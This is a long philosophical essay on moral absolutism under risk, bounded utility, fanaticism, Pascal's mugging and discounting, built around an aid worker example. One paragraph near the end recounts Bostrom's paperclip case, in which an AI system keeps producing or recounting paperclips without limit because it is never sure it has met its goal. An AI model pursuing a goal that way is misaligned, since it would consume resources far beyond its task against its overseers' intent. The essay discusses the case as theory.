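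Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem separately. On his view, an absolutist theory assesses one choice at a time, as it does when it forbids a lie now even to prevent five of one's own lies later. It therefore doesn't assess the two shootings together against the threshold, and if one may shoot each skier, one may shoot both.

Jackson and Smith ask about a crack shot who can kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that she still makes two choices, but carries them out with a single movement. The hard case is a shooter who can only kill both or neither. She has just one choice, and it carries a 17% risk, so she must let all twenty people die. If she could also shoot the skiers separately, she would be allowed to kill both with one bullet. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that every absolutist who accepts any risk must draw a strange line somewhere in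 the following series.

1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do so, with different potential victims and different groups to save.
3. One person may do so a thousand times in her life.
4. She may run all thousand risks at the same moment.
5. She may run them by pressing one button, when she could have pressed a thousand separate ones.
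6. She may press the button when it is the only one there is.
7. She may press it even if the risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

At the end, she knowingly kills ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should resist at step 6, the step from many buttons to one. The step to linked risks is also a bad place to resist, because before it the chance that somebody dies was already about 99.996% and the average number of deaths was ten.

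### What Lee-Stronach proves

Some other rule might still avoid these problems. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves results about which kinds of absolutism can satisfy five conditions, instead of checking rules case by case.

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Action guidance | Every act is either permissible or impermissible, and not both. |
| Permissible risk | Some acts are permissible although they might break the rule. |
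| Impermissible risk | Some acts are absolutely forbidden although they might not break the rule. |
| Moral equivalence | The verdict does not depend on whether we describe the same acts one by one or as a single plan. |
| Moral dominance | If the only two acts available do equal good and one is less wrongful, only that one is permissible. |

The first result concerns theories in which the permissibility of a risky act depends only on its own prospect, not on how it compares with the alternatives. Allowing some risks and forbidding others requires a threshold for the probability of a violation, the average number of violations or some other measure of risk. Enough permissible acts will then add up to a plan that crosses the threshold. So these theories can't satisfy the first four conditions together if we also assume separability, meaning that each moral feature of an act adds the same value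 whatever other features the act has.

Such theories also violate moral dominance. Suppose two acts do equal good, but one has a 20% chance of killing an innocent person and the other has a 90% chance. If one must choose between them, a 10% threshold forbids both without ranking the safer one higher.

Absolutists might therefore compare acts by their expected moral value. Lee-Stronach proves that this can't work either, if moral values are real numbers and separability holds. Under separability the good has no upper limit, so with enough people it outweighs any finite negative value, as before.

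Two kinds of rule satisfy all five conditions and keep the constraint. One ranks acts by expected rightness and uses expected good only to break ties. The other limits how much the lesser good can count when it competes with doing right, then maximises expected value as usual.

However, the list satisfies "permissible risk" only weakly. It permits a risky act when no alternative is safer, but if there is a safer alternative, such as staying at home, it forbids the risky act whatever the benefit. Critics object to this result. Lee-Stronach defends the priority by appealing to Kant, who held that the worth of other goods depends on a good will, so helping people has little or no moral value if one tortures a child to do it. This explains well why benefits gained by wrongdoing might not count, but not why benefits should stop counting because of a one in a billion chance of wrongdoing.

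With a limit, a lot depends on which benefits it applies to. Suppose it applies only to good that the aid worker achieves by lying. People she helps honestly count for 1 each, people she helps by lying count for nothing, and a lie costs 30. She will never tell a certain lie if she has an honest option. But take a road to 10,000 people on which she is 99% sure to lie. Its expected value is

0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 30 = 70.3

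so she prefers it to helping forty people honestly. With enough people at the end of the road, she would accept any chance of lying short of certainty, which makes her rule almost as idle as one that forbids only certain violations.

The limit can instead apply to all good, as in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* and the earlier function U = g − M, where g never exceeds 1. No benefit can then justify a chance of lying greater than 1/M. This avoids the agglomeration problem, but it makes whether an act is right depend on earlier acts. Suppose helping n people is worth n/(n + 50) and a lie subtracts 1. A trip that helps fifty people with a 40% chance of a lie is worth taking, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A second such trip adds only about 0.17, which is less than 0.4, so it isn't worth taking. The second trip is wrong because of how many people she has already helped, much as one juror needed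 more proof than another because of an earlier trial.

### Ignoring small risks

Lexical priorities become more practical if the agent may ignore very small risks. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that decision theory has the tools to make such priorities workable, and ignoring very small risks is the tool that handles everyday cases. A driver who puts lives ahead of any number of headaches can still go to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend if she ignores a one in ten million chance of killing someone.

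But how small a risk is depends on how finely we describe it. In Barrington's example, two military commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. He can't ignore that risk, so he mustn't fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. Each outcome has only a 0.2% chance, so she ignores both and fires.

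Martin Smith shows that the problem can leave the theory with no verdict. An agent can give a friend with a headache one of ten million identical pills, ten of which are poisonous. The agent ignores any outcome with a chance below one in five million. If we treat "a poisonous pill" as one outcome, its chance is one in a million and it counts. If we list the ten poisonous pills separately, each has a chance of one in ten million and none of them counts. If we list every pill separately, the agent must ignore all ten million outcomes, and there is nothing left to average. Lee-Stronach's version always leaves something to average, because it ignores an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the act's most likely outcome, but Smith points out that further subdivision can still change the verdict.

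Smith's solution uses two notions of risk. We still use probabilities to average each entry in the list, but whether we may ignore an outcome depends on how abnormal it would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as brake failure or someone running into the road. Picking a poisonous pill from a mixed pile needs no special explanation, however large the pile. So the friend may ignore the crash but not the poison, even if the two are equally improbable. Dividing up the poisonous pills makes no difference, because picking any one of them is as normal as picking any other.

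This gives absolutists an answer to the earlier argument that compared a gamble on death with crossing a street for a $10 bill. Smith calls the comparison "specious" because death is a normal result of the gamble but not of crossing a street. Many people seem to feel a difference between these risks, but standard expected utility theory can't represent it if the probabilities and prizes are the same.

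The model also gives a clear answer to the agglomeration problem. On Smith's axioms, "either X or Y happens" is as abnormal as whichever of the two is less abnormal. So if we may ignore a fatal crash on each of a billion drives, we may also ignore the possibility of a fatal crash on at least one of them. But if each drive has a one in ten million chance of killing someone, about a hundred people will die, and a transport minister who ignored those deaths would be making a terrible mistake. Smith acknowledges that an outcome can be both abnormal and highly probable, calls this troubling and leaves a full treatment for later. He suggests using a stricter standard of abnormality when the stakes are high, and his theory allows people to ignore abnormal outcomes but does not require it. These points weaken the objection, but the model still gives the minister no reason to count the deaths.

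### Stefánsson's trilemma

Economists and philosophers have also used lists to interpret the precautionary principle, which gives special weight to avoiding catastrophes in environmental law and public health. The chance of a catastrophe comes first on the list, and ordinary costs and benefits come second. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that this model leads to one of three bad results, and that the same is true of the models of Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith.

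Suppose a government has an absolute rule against risking a catastrophe, which it defines as x or more patients in intensive care. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1, and the economic benefit of avoiding a lockdown seems worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts x, just one more patient. The government can't be certain that he is wrong, so under its rule no economic benefit can justify avoiding a lockdown.

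Suppose "catastrophe" is vague and one more patient never turns an acceptable situation into a catastrophe. Then the government's preferences run in a circle. Starting from an acceptable policy, each step adds one patient and enough money to compensate, so each policy is better than the one before. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic, so it is worse than the first. The remaining possibility is that for some pair of neighbouring policies, it is unclear which is better and the government is not allowed to choose either. If those are its only options, it has no permissible choice.

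A rule against lying may avoid this version, since telling a lie is more of a yes-or-no matter than the number of patients in intensive care, but it doesn't avoid it once the agent ignores small risks. Suppose the colleague ignores any chance of lying that is "small enough", and adding 0.1% never makes a small enough chance too large. Each of a hundred roads reaches one more person than the road before it and adds 0.1% to the chance of a lie. He prefers each road to the one before it, but he won't accept the 10% chance on the last road, so he prefers the first road to the last. If he uses a precise cut-off instead, a change of 0.1% at the cut-off will outweigh reaching any number of people. Smith's degrees of abnormality are also precise, so a difference of one degree can have the same effect.

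A precise cut-off seems the least bad of the three, since it at least gives the colleague consistent preferences. Without any cut-off, the pure list is just as extreme at zero, because any risk above zero to the first item outweighs everything below it. Stefánsson's example is the fear in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and end humanity. The fear was almost certainly groundless, but nobody could assign it a probability of exactly zero. A government that put human survival first on its list would have had to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits.

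### Giving the rule a finite weight

Huemer recommends giving up absolute rules. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. According to Tarsney, Seth Lazar takes this approach in two papers from 2017, giving moral considerations finite values and using a broadly standard decision theory. For deontologists who are not absolutists, Colyvan, Cox and Steele offer a similar model in which obligations have very large finite values instead of infinite ones.

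Let W, the weight of killing an innocent person measured in lives saved, be 50. Shooting the skier saves ten people, so it is justified if 50p is less than 10, where p is the chance that the skier is innocent. That chance must therefore be below 20%. At 9%, the risk counts as 4.5 lives against ten. For both skiers it counts as 9 against twenty, so one may shoot both, with either two bullets or one. This works because the average numbers of violations add up. For the same reason, every jury can use the same standard of proof, however many trials there have been.

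This approach also has a switching point, at 20%, but shooting is only slightly better than not shooting at 19.9% and only slightly worse at 20.1%. With a lexical rule, the same small change can turn a risk that saving ten lives would justify into one that no number would justify.

A deontologist can use this method without agreeing that only good results matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that utility can measure how strong the reasons are for choosing an outcome, rather than how good the outcome is. These reasons can depend on who is acting. If W applies only to killings that the agent herself commits now, she still won't kill one person to stop two other people from killing one each. She can also give a white lie a much smaller weight than a killing, which Tarsney's 50% threshold doesn't allow.

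Tarsney objects that the approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology, and that the resulting theory is less attractive than either utilitarianism or absolutism because it sacrifices simplicity to fit doubtful intuitions. The first complaint is overstated, since constraints survive and only their absoluteness goes. Aboodi and colleagues, whom Tarsney cites, say that hardly any secular deontologist today is an absolutist anyway. (Tarsney thinks Huemer's list of absolutists is evidence against this.)

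The problem is that the risks the agent is willing to take limit how large W can be. If she would run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten, W must be less than 1,000, so she must also be willing to kill an innocent person for certain to save a thousand. If she would accept a one in ten million chance of killing someone to cure a friend's headache with a painkiller, ten million headaches must outweigh a death. She can avoid these conclusions by raising W, but then she must also refuse the smaller risks, including giving her friend the painkiller.

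## Utility with an upper limit

If a rule has a finite weight, enough good can justify any risk of breaking it. Likewise, a tiny chance of enough good can outweigh anything the aid worker could do for certain. Suppose a stranger at a checkpoint asks for the medicine she is taking to forty people, and promises in return to cure a trillion people on other planets by magic. She gives him a one in a billion chance of being able to do it. If each person counts equally, his offer is worth as much as helping 1,000 people for certain, so she should hand over the medicine. If she thinks the chance is even lower, he can offset that by promising to cure more people.

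Nick Bostrom published the original Pascal's mugging story in 2009, after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Barrington's retelling, Pascal gives a mugger his wallet in return for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Philosophers call the view behind such choices fanaticism. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any finite good and any chance above zero, that chance of a large enough finite good is better than having the first good for sure.

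The St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, raises a similar problem. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player gets 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth flip. The expected payment is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although three games in four pay no more than $4. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, which can be enough to give this game a finite value. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that doesn't help if the payments are in utility. Infinity isn't essential to the puzzle either. In a version by Monton that Barrington describes, the game stops after 999 flips and pays in days of life. Someone with 1,000 days left who values every day equally should be willing to pay 999 of them to play. She would then have a seven in eight chance of being left with fewer than ten.

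### How a ceiling blocks the offer

Suppose the aid worker's utility for helping n people is

u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/1000)

The first thousand people are worth ½, and each further thousand is worth half as much as the thousand before, so the total never reaches 1. The table compares this function with one that counts everyone equally.

| Option | Everyone counts equally | With the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
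| Help 40 people for certain | 40 | 0.027 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of helping a trillion | 1,000 | 0.000000001 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of helping 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹¹ | 0.000000001 |

With the ceiling, a one-in-a-billion chance of anything is worth at most a billionth of the maximum utility. Helping forty people is worth about 27 million times that, and she would refuse the stranger even if she could help only one patient.

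Making each extra person count for less than the one before isn't enough. If her utility were the square root of the number of people she helps, the stranger could persuade her by promising to cure more than 4 × 10¹⁹ people. Giving small probabilities less weight, as Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion allows, doesn't help either. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that a chance p of a payoff y is then worth r(p) × u(y), where r(p) is the adjusted probability. If r(p) is above zero, this product grows indefinitely with y unless u has an upper limit.

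The aid worker's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the formula gives their utility function. A ceiling is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that coherent preferences can be written as one utility function. The dispute is about whether such preferences are reasonable.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

The axioms allow utility to rise without limit if they cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes, but not if they also cover gambles with infinitely many, like the St Petersburg game. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a bounded utility function.

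Utility without an upper limit can conflict with continuity. Suppose each person helped counts equally, without limit, and the St Petersburg game pays in people helped. Playing the game is better than helping forty people, which is better than helping nobody. Continuity therefore requires some chance of playing, with nobody helped otherwise, that is exactly as good as helping forty people for certain. If the chance is one in a billion, each possible flip adds a billionth to the expected number of people helped. The first 41 billion flips add 41, and the rest of the game can only add more. The gamble is therefore better than helping forty people, and the same is true for any other chance above zero. A ceiling on utility prevents this conflict because no game can then have an infinite expected utility.

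Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, already cover gambles of this kind. Peter Fishburn later showed that these axioms imply bounded utility.

Without a ceiling, the St Petersburg game is also better than every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two independent games. The two tickets are equally good beforehand, but once you learn what the second game paid, you would rather have a ticket for the first, whatever the amount. They construct a similar gamble for any fanatical theory, even one that doesn't use expected utility. Russell argues for ceilings from the principle that if one option would be at least as good as another whatever you learned, it is at least as good now. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle rules out fanaticism.

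Some games have no expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the Pasadena game, in which a player whose first heads comes on flip n wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The expected value would be 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, but we can make this series add up to any number by reordering its terms. The Altadena game pays a dollar more in every case. It is obviously better, but we can't show this by comparing expected values. Vann McGee's view that utility should be bounded would also resolve these paradoxes.

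The aid worker can't be certain that nobody will ever offer her such a game. If she allows any chance above zero of a game with infinite expected utility, that chance has infinite expected utility too.

### Fifty thousand small trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on.

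| Trades accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of happy life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^50,000 |
| Probability of getting them | 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the years by ten and makes them only 0.1% less likely, so each seems worth accepting. But after 50,000 trades, the person is almost certain to die that night.

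Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such prospects has at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness, their name for fanaticism.
- Timidity: for some payoff and some slight drop in its probability, no larger payoff can make up for the drop. This holds however strictly we define "slight".
- Intransitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

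To see why, suppose someone isn't timid. Then for every slight drop in probability, she will accept some larger payoff as compensation. A finite series of slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If her preferences are transitive, she prefers the last prospect in the series to the first, so she is reckless.

A utility function requires transitive preferences, so anyone who wants one must choose between timidity and recklessness. Under expected utility theory, the choice depends on whether utility has an upper limit. A chance p of y is better than x for certain if u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. Without an upper limit, some y meets this condition however small p is, so the agent is reckless, while an upper limit makes the agent timid.

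If the trades were in people helped instead of years, the aid worker would accept the first four under her utility function. They give her a 99.6% chance of helping 10,000 people, with an expected utility of 0.99503. She would refuse the fifth, which offers a 99.5% chance of helping 100,000, because its expected utility is lower, at 0.99501. She would still refuse if the 100,000 were replaced by any larger number.

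### What a ceiling costs

The utility function that makes the aid worker refuse the fifth trade also leads to worse choices. She would rather help 1,000 people for certain than have a 49% chance of helping all eight billion people on Earth. She would also rather help 10,000 for certain than have a 99.9% chance of helping eight billion.

Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with a trillion raises the point at which extra people stop mattering much, so the aid worker is no longer too cautious about ordinary large numbers. But the stranger's offer becomes attractive again. She would now give up helping 700 people for certain in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of helping a trillion. Kosonen notes that cases like Pascal's mugging don't require unbounded utility, only a very high ceiling.

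Beckstead and Thomas show how little additional benefits count when utility is near its upper limit. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring a person's utility very close to that limit. One option gives her those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. She may have to choose the first option, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

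Expected utility can still favor long shots when utility has a ceiling. In another of their cases, the people of Utopia have excellent lives, and their historians are almost sure that past generations did too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past. If history went well, the world is already near the ceiling, so the first policy adds almost nothing. The second may therefore have the higher expected utility, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

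Kosonen raises a different problem, which is that anyone who adds up people's wellbeing and then puts a ceiling on the total sometimes prefers prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose the aid worker's function applies to years of healthy life instead of people. She can give each of 1,000 patients one extra year, or flip a single coin that gives them all either three extra years or nothing. If each patient cares about the expected number of years, all of them prefer the coin flip, which gives each an average of 1.5. But the sure year has a utility of 0.5 and the coin flip only 0.4375, so she chooses the sure year even though every patient prefers the coin flip.

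### People in distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

A well-known objection to the view that we should raise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives is that it makes ancient history relevant to present choices. Whether it is good to have a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection.

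One utility function with an upper limit is n / (n + 50), where n is the number of people anyone has ever helped. If n starts at zero, helping 50 people for certain has a utility of 0.5, which is better than a 60% chance of helping 200, with an expected utility of 0.48. But if Egyptian doctors helped 1,000 people long ago, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.957 compared with 0.955 for the certain option.

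The function 1 − 2^(−n/1000) avoids this problem. Adding a known number of past patients to n only changes the function's scale and zero point, so the aid worker's choices between numbers of people stay the same. But it does change how she trades off helping people against other values. Suppose telling a lie lowers her utility by 0.01. If the count starts at zero, she will lie to help fifteen people. If it starts at 10,000, helping everyone else in the world would add less than 0.001, so she won't lie however many people it would help.

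Even her choices about how many people to help can change if she doesn't know what happens far away. Her function illustrates a general argument by Beckstead and Thomas. Project A has a 90% chance of helping eight billion people, and project B has a 0.1% chance of helping 10,000. In a distant galaxy, doctors will help 10,000 people if and only if A would succeed.

| | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% | Expected utility |
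| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.9000 |
| B alone | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| A and the distant people | 8 billion + 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9000 |
| B and the distant people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.9001 |

Project A is far better when considered alone, but the aid worker prefers B once she includes the distant people. She could avoid this by counting only the people she herself helps. That may suit someone with a personal project, but not someone who wants the world to go well whoever is responsible.

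The objection relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Russell replies that if only the number of people matters, this principle is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, so nobody should accept it in full, whether or not utility has an upper limit. Wilkinson's short proof compares two prospects whose outcomes are numbers of people helped. Prospect H starts a St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads, and prospect T starts one if it lands tails. H and T are equally good. The proof then adds to both a distant game that starts on heads and gives the same results as H.

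- With H, nobody gets help half the time. Otherwise both games run, helping 4, 8 or 16 people and so on, with chances of ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on.
- With T, exactly one game runs however the coin lands. It helps 2, 4, 8 or 16 people and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on.

The lists match except that T helps two people where H helps none. T is now better, even though the distant game is the same in both cases.

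Russell concludes that we should trust our intuitions about separability less, but this only partly answers the objection, because the proof needs infinitely many outcomes and projects A and B need only three. A separability principle restricted to finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and would still support the argument for fanaticism. Russell leaves open whether the restricted principle is true, but asks what could justify it without also justifying the full one.

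Another of Russell's models keeps separability and the ceiling by giving each region its own bounded function and adding the results. Distant events then cancel out, and the aid worker chooses project A. The drawback is that the total value depends on where people are. On her function, a thousand people in each of two galaxies are worth ½ + ½ = 1, while two thousand in one galaxy are worth only ¾. Once a distant galaxy's value is close to its ceiling, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here.

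Wilkinson solves this by weakening separability so that it applies only to backgrounds unrelated to the options. Neither the distant doctors nor the distant game meets this condition, but events in ancient Egypt usually would. The weaker principle still leads to fanaticism. Someone might be so unsure about ancient Egypt that they can't rule out any amount of good or bad there. Wilkinson uses a theorem of Tarsney's to show that if this uncertainty is spread widely enough, a long shot with a higher expected value stochastically dominates a safe option once we add the background to both. By the weaker principle, the long shot must also be better without the background.

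This argument may prove too much because, as Wilkinson acknowledges, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory and so rules out even mild risk aversion. It also requires backgrounds that could be arbitrarily bad. If the past can only add to the number of people helped, the aid worker's function satisfies the weaker principle.

The function has a ceiling but no floor, so harms, counted as negative numbers, can have unlimited weight. She would rather see 20,000 people harmed for certain than accept a one-in-a-billion risk of harm to 50,000, because the expected utilities are about −1.05 million and −1.13 million respectively. Russell proves that if known backgrounds never matter, then given a version of independence and some modest assumptions, we must be fanatical about goods or about harms. Adding a floor would prevent fanaticism about harms, but Beckstead and Thomas find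 a limit on badness especially implausible, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

### Ignoring small probabilities

We could ignore very small probabilities instead of limiting utility. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat them as zero, whatever the utilities. If the aid worker ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million, she can refuse the stranger without putting an upper limit on the value of helping people.

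This policy violates independence. Suppose she prefers helping fifty people to helping forty, and she is offered two gambles. The first gives a one in two million chance of helping fifty, the second gives the same chance of helping forty, and both otherwise lead to the same third outcome. She ignores the small chances, so she is indifferent between the gambles, but independence requires her to prefer the first. She therefore has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whereas someone whose utility has an upper limit does. Kosonen argues that this violation exposes people who ignore small probabilities to a money pump that is difficult to escape.

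Barrington's *Ignoring the Improbable* describes a clinician who ignores risks below one in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and a dose dyed pink has a one in a million chance. The clinician ignores both risks, so has no preference between the doses, although the pink one is a hundred times deadlier.

Moving the threshold between the two risks fixes this choice, but if a third dose becomes available that is ten times safer than the ordinary one, the clinician must lower the threshold again to prefer it. The ordinary dose then carries a risk that counts. If any risk that counts rules out a dose, the clinician who preferred the ordinary dose to no vaccine now prefers no vaccine, so the preference between those two options is menu-dependent, meaning it changes with what else is available.

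As in the example of the commanders and their missiles, what the policy recommends also depends on how we divide up the possibilities, because several chances that each round to zero can add up to one that counts. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and uses the extremes at either end only to break ties. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts then makes no difference. But the threshold still matters too much. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one. And if the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good is still better, which is almost as fanatical as the choices the policy was meant to prevent.

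### Why a capped goal does not cap effort

A target sets an upper limit on utility that an agent can reach, so one might expect her to stop once she reaches it. Suppose the aid worker wants only that at least fifty people get medicine. Her utility is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so her expected utility is the probability of meeting the target.

She sends a truck that has a 98% chance of getting through with enough medicine. A second truck, with an independent 98% chance, raises the probability of success to 99.96%, and a third raises it to 99.9992%. Each truck increases her expected utility, although she needs only one delivery. Even after the medicine arrives, she has a reason to count the patients again, because someone may have miscounted them.

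Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of an AI system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The system would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it would have a reason to keep making them. If the goal were exactly a million, it would have a reason to keep counting them.

As an expected-utility maximiser, the aid worker will stop sending trucks only if her utility function includes something else she cares about. If each truck lowers her utility by 0.001, she sends the second, which adds 0.0196 to the probability of success, but not the third, which adds only 0.0004. If the function gives no weight to fuel, drivers or honesty, she will sacrifice any amount of them for any increase in the probability. She could also decide that 98% is good enough, but then she would be satisficing instead of maximising expected utility.

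## Discounting distant outcomes

Unlike a ceiling or a target, a discount puts no limit on utility. The half weight the aid worker gives people more than ten kilometres away is a number in her formula. But distance depends on where she is, and delay depends on when she is choosing. If her weights change as she moves or as time passes, the formula that describes her preferences today may not describe them tomorrow.

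### A constant rate

The standard way to discount the future is exponential. If u(x₀) is the good she does today, u(x₁) the good she does tomorrow and so on, her utility is

U = u(x₀) + ρ × u(x₁) + ρ² × u(x₂) + …

where the discount factor ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose u counts people helped and ρ is 0.6, which is far steeper than anyone would defend but makes the arithmetic easy. Helping 150 people tomorrow is then worth 90, so she would rather help 100 today. If both dates are ten days further off, the values shrink to about 0.60 and 0.54. The ratio is still 100 to 90, and she makes the same choice.

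More ordinary discount rates also have large effects over long periods. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives the smallest return that would justify investing a dollar now. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, it is about $16 if the return comes in 200 years and about $1.1 million if it comes in 1,000 years. At 2.7%, it is about $206 in 200 years and about $372 billion in 1,000 years.

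Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of cases. His later version has five axioms for ranking streams, which are endless sequences of daily outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Continuity | Changing every day of a stream by a tiny amount does not drastically change its place in the ranking. |
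| Sensitivity | What happens today sometimes makes a difference. |
| Independence | How she trades today off against tomorrow does not depend on what happens later, and how she ranks later days does not depend on today. |
| Stationarity | If two streams begin with the same day, removing that day and moving everything else forward by one day does not change which she prefers. |
| Monotonicity | A stream that is at least as good on every day is at least as good overall. |

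If a complete and transitive ranking of bounded streams satisfies all five axioms, the formula for U represents it. Roughly, independence lets us score each day separately and add the scores. By stationarity, she must rank streams that start tomorrow just as she ranks streams that start today, so delaying the same amount of good by a day always multiplies its score by the same number ρ. If ρ were 1 or more, a stream with one unit of good every day would have an infinite total. So ρ must be less than 1, even though none of the axioms explicitly assumes impatience. The axioms don't determine how far below 1 it is.

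Koopmans's axioms also put a ceiling on each day's utility when applied to every possible stream, as Savage's axioms do for gambles. Koopmans did not foresee this consequence, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) explain in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. Without a ceiling, the good done each day could grow faster than the discount shrinks it. They avoid the ceiling by ranking only streams with a finite discounted total. To test for such streams, they check that a sufficiently remote future hardly matters: if a stream is better than some constant one, it must still be better when the constant replaces everything after some late enough day.

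### Weights that depend on delay

Now suppose the aid worker's weight for each day is 1/(1 + days of delay). This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. She can use a shipment to help 100 people on a given date, or hold it for a day and help 150.

| Days until the earlier date | 100 people on that date | 150 people a day later | She prefers to |
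| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 | wait |
| 2 | 33.3 | 37.5 | wait |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | do either |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | deliver at once |

She learns nothing new in those ten days, and her plan still changes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that the same is true of any discount by delay that isn't exponential. Let λ(d) be the weight she gives to a day that is d days away. For her to stick to today's plan whatever the options are, tomorrow's weights for the remaining days must be today's weights multiplied by one positive number. Two dates that are d + 1 and d + 2 days away today will be d and d + 1 days away tomorrow, so

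λ(d + 2) / λ(d + 1) = λ(d + 1) / λ(d)

for every d. All these ratios therefore equal some number k, and λ(d) = kᵈ. Her own weights fail because their ratios are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. (Someone who doesn't discount at all passes, with k = 1.)

The result doesn't cover weights that depend on the date itself. Strotz imagines drinking champagne next September 26. He might give that day a particular weight because it is a certain time away, or because it is his birthday. Only the first weight changes as the day approaches. If the aid worker's weights were 1/(1 + days after 1 January), she would prefer helping 150 people on 12 January to helping 100 on 11 January, and she would still prefer it when 11 January came. Her weights would violate stationarity, since she would prefer helping 100 people on 1 January to helping 150 on 2 January, but one utility function would represent her preferences every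 day. This would also be true if she counted Tuesdays triple.

A person whose weights depend on delay has a different utility function each day. Strotz compares such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Each has his own favourites, and while he is in charge he may tie up the estate in a trust or spend heavily on them.

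People also bind their later selves. Strotz had his university pay him over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Someone who can't bind herself this way can still predict what she will do and choose the best plan she will actually follow.

Her behaviour may then look as if it came from a single function. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* discusses a case in which each day's utility is the logarithm of that day's consumption. Suppose the aid worker has 330 doses to hand out over three days, measures each day's good by the logarithm of the number of doses given, and uses the weights 1, ½ and ⅓.

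| | Today | Tomorrow | The day after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she would like, as of today | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| What she will do | 180 | 100 | 50 |

Someone with fixed weights of 18, 10 and 5 for the three dates would also hand out 180, 100 and 50 doses, and would never want to revise the plan. Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, shows more generally that if interest rates are constant and a household always spends a set proportion of its lifetime wealth, either consistent preferences or continual replanning could explain its spending.

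But the two people have different preferences, which would show if they were offered a way to lock in today's plan. The aid worker would give up one of today's doses for the lock, because by today's weights 179, 90 and 60 doses are better than 180, 100 and 50. The person with fixed weights would give up nothing. So the fixed weights correctly describe how the aid worker hands out doses, but they don't describe her preferences.

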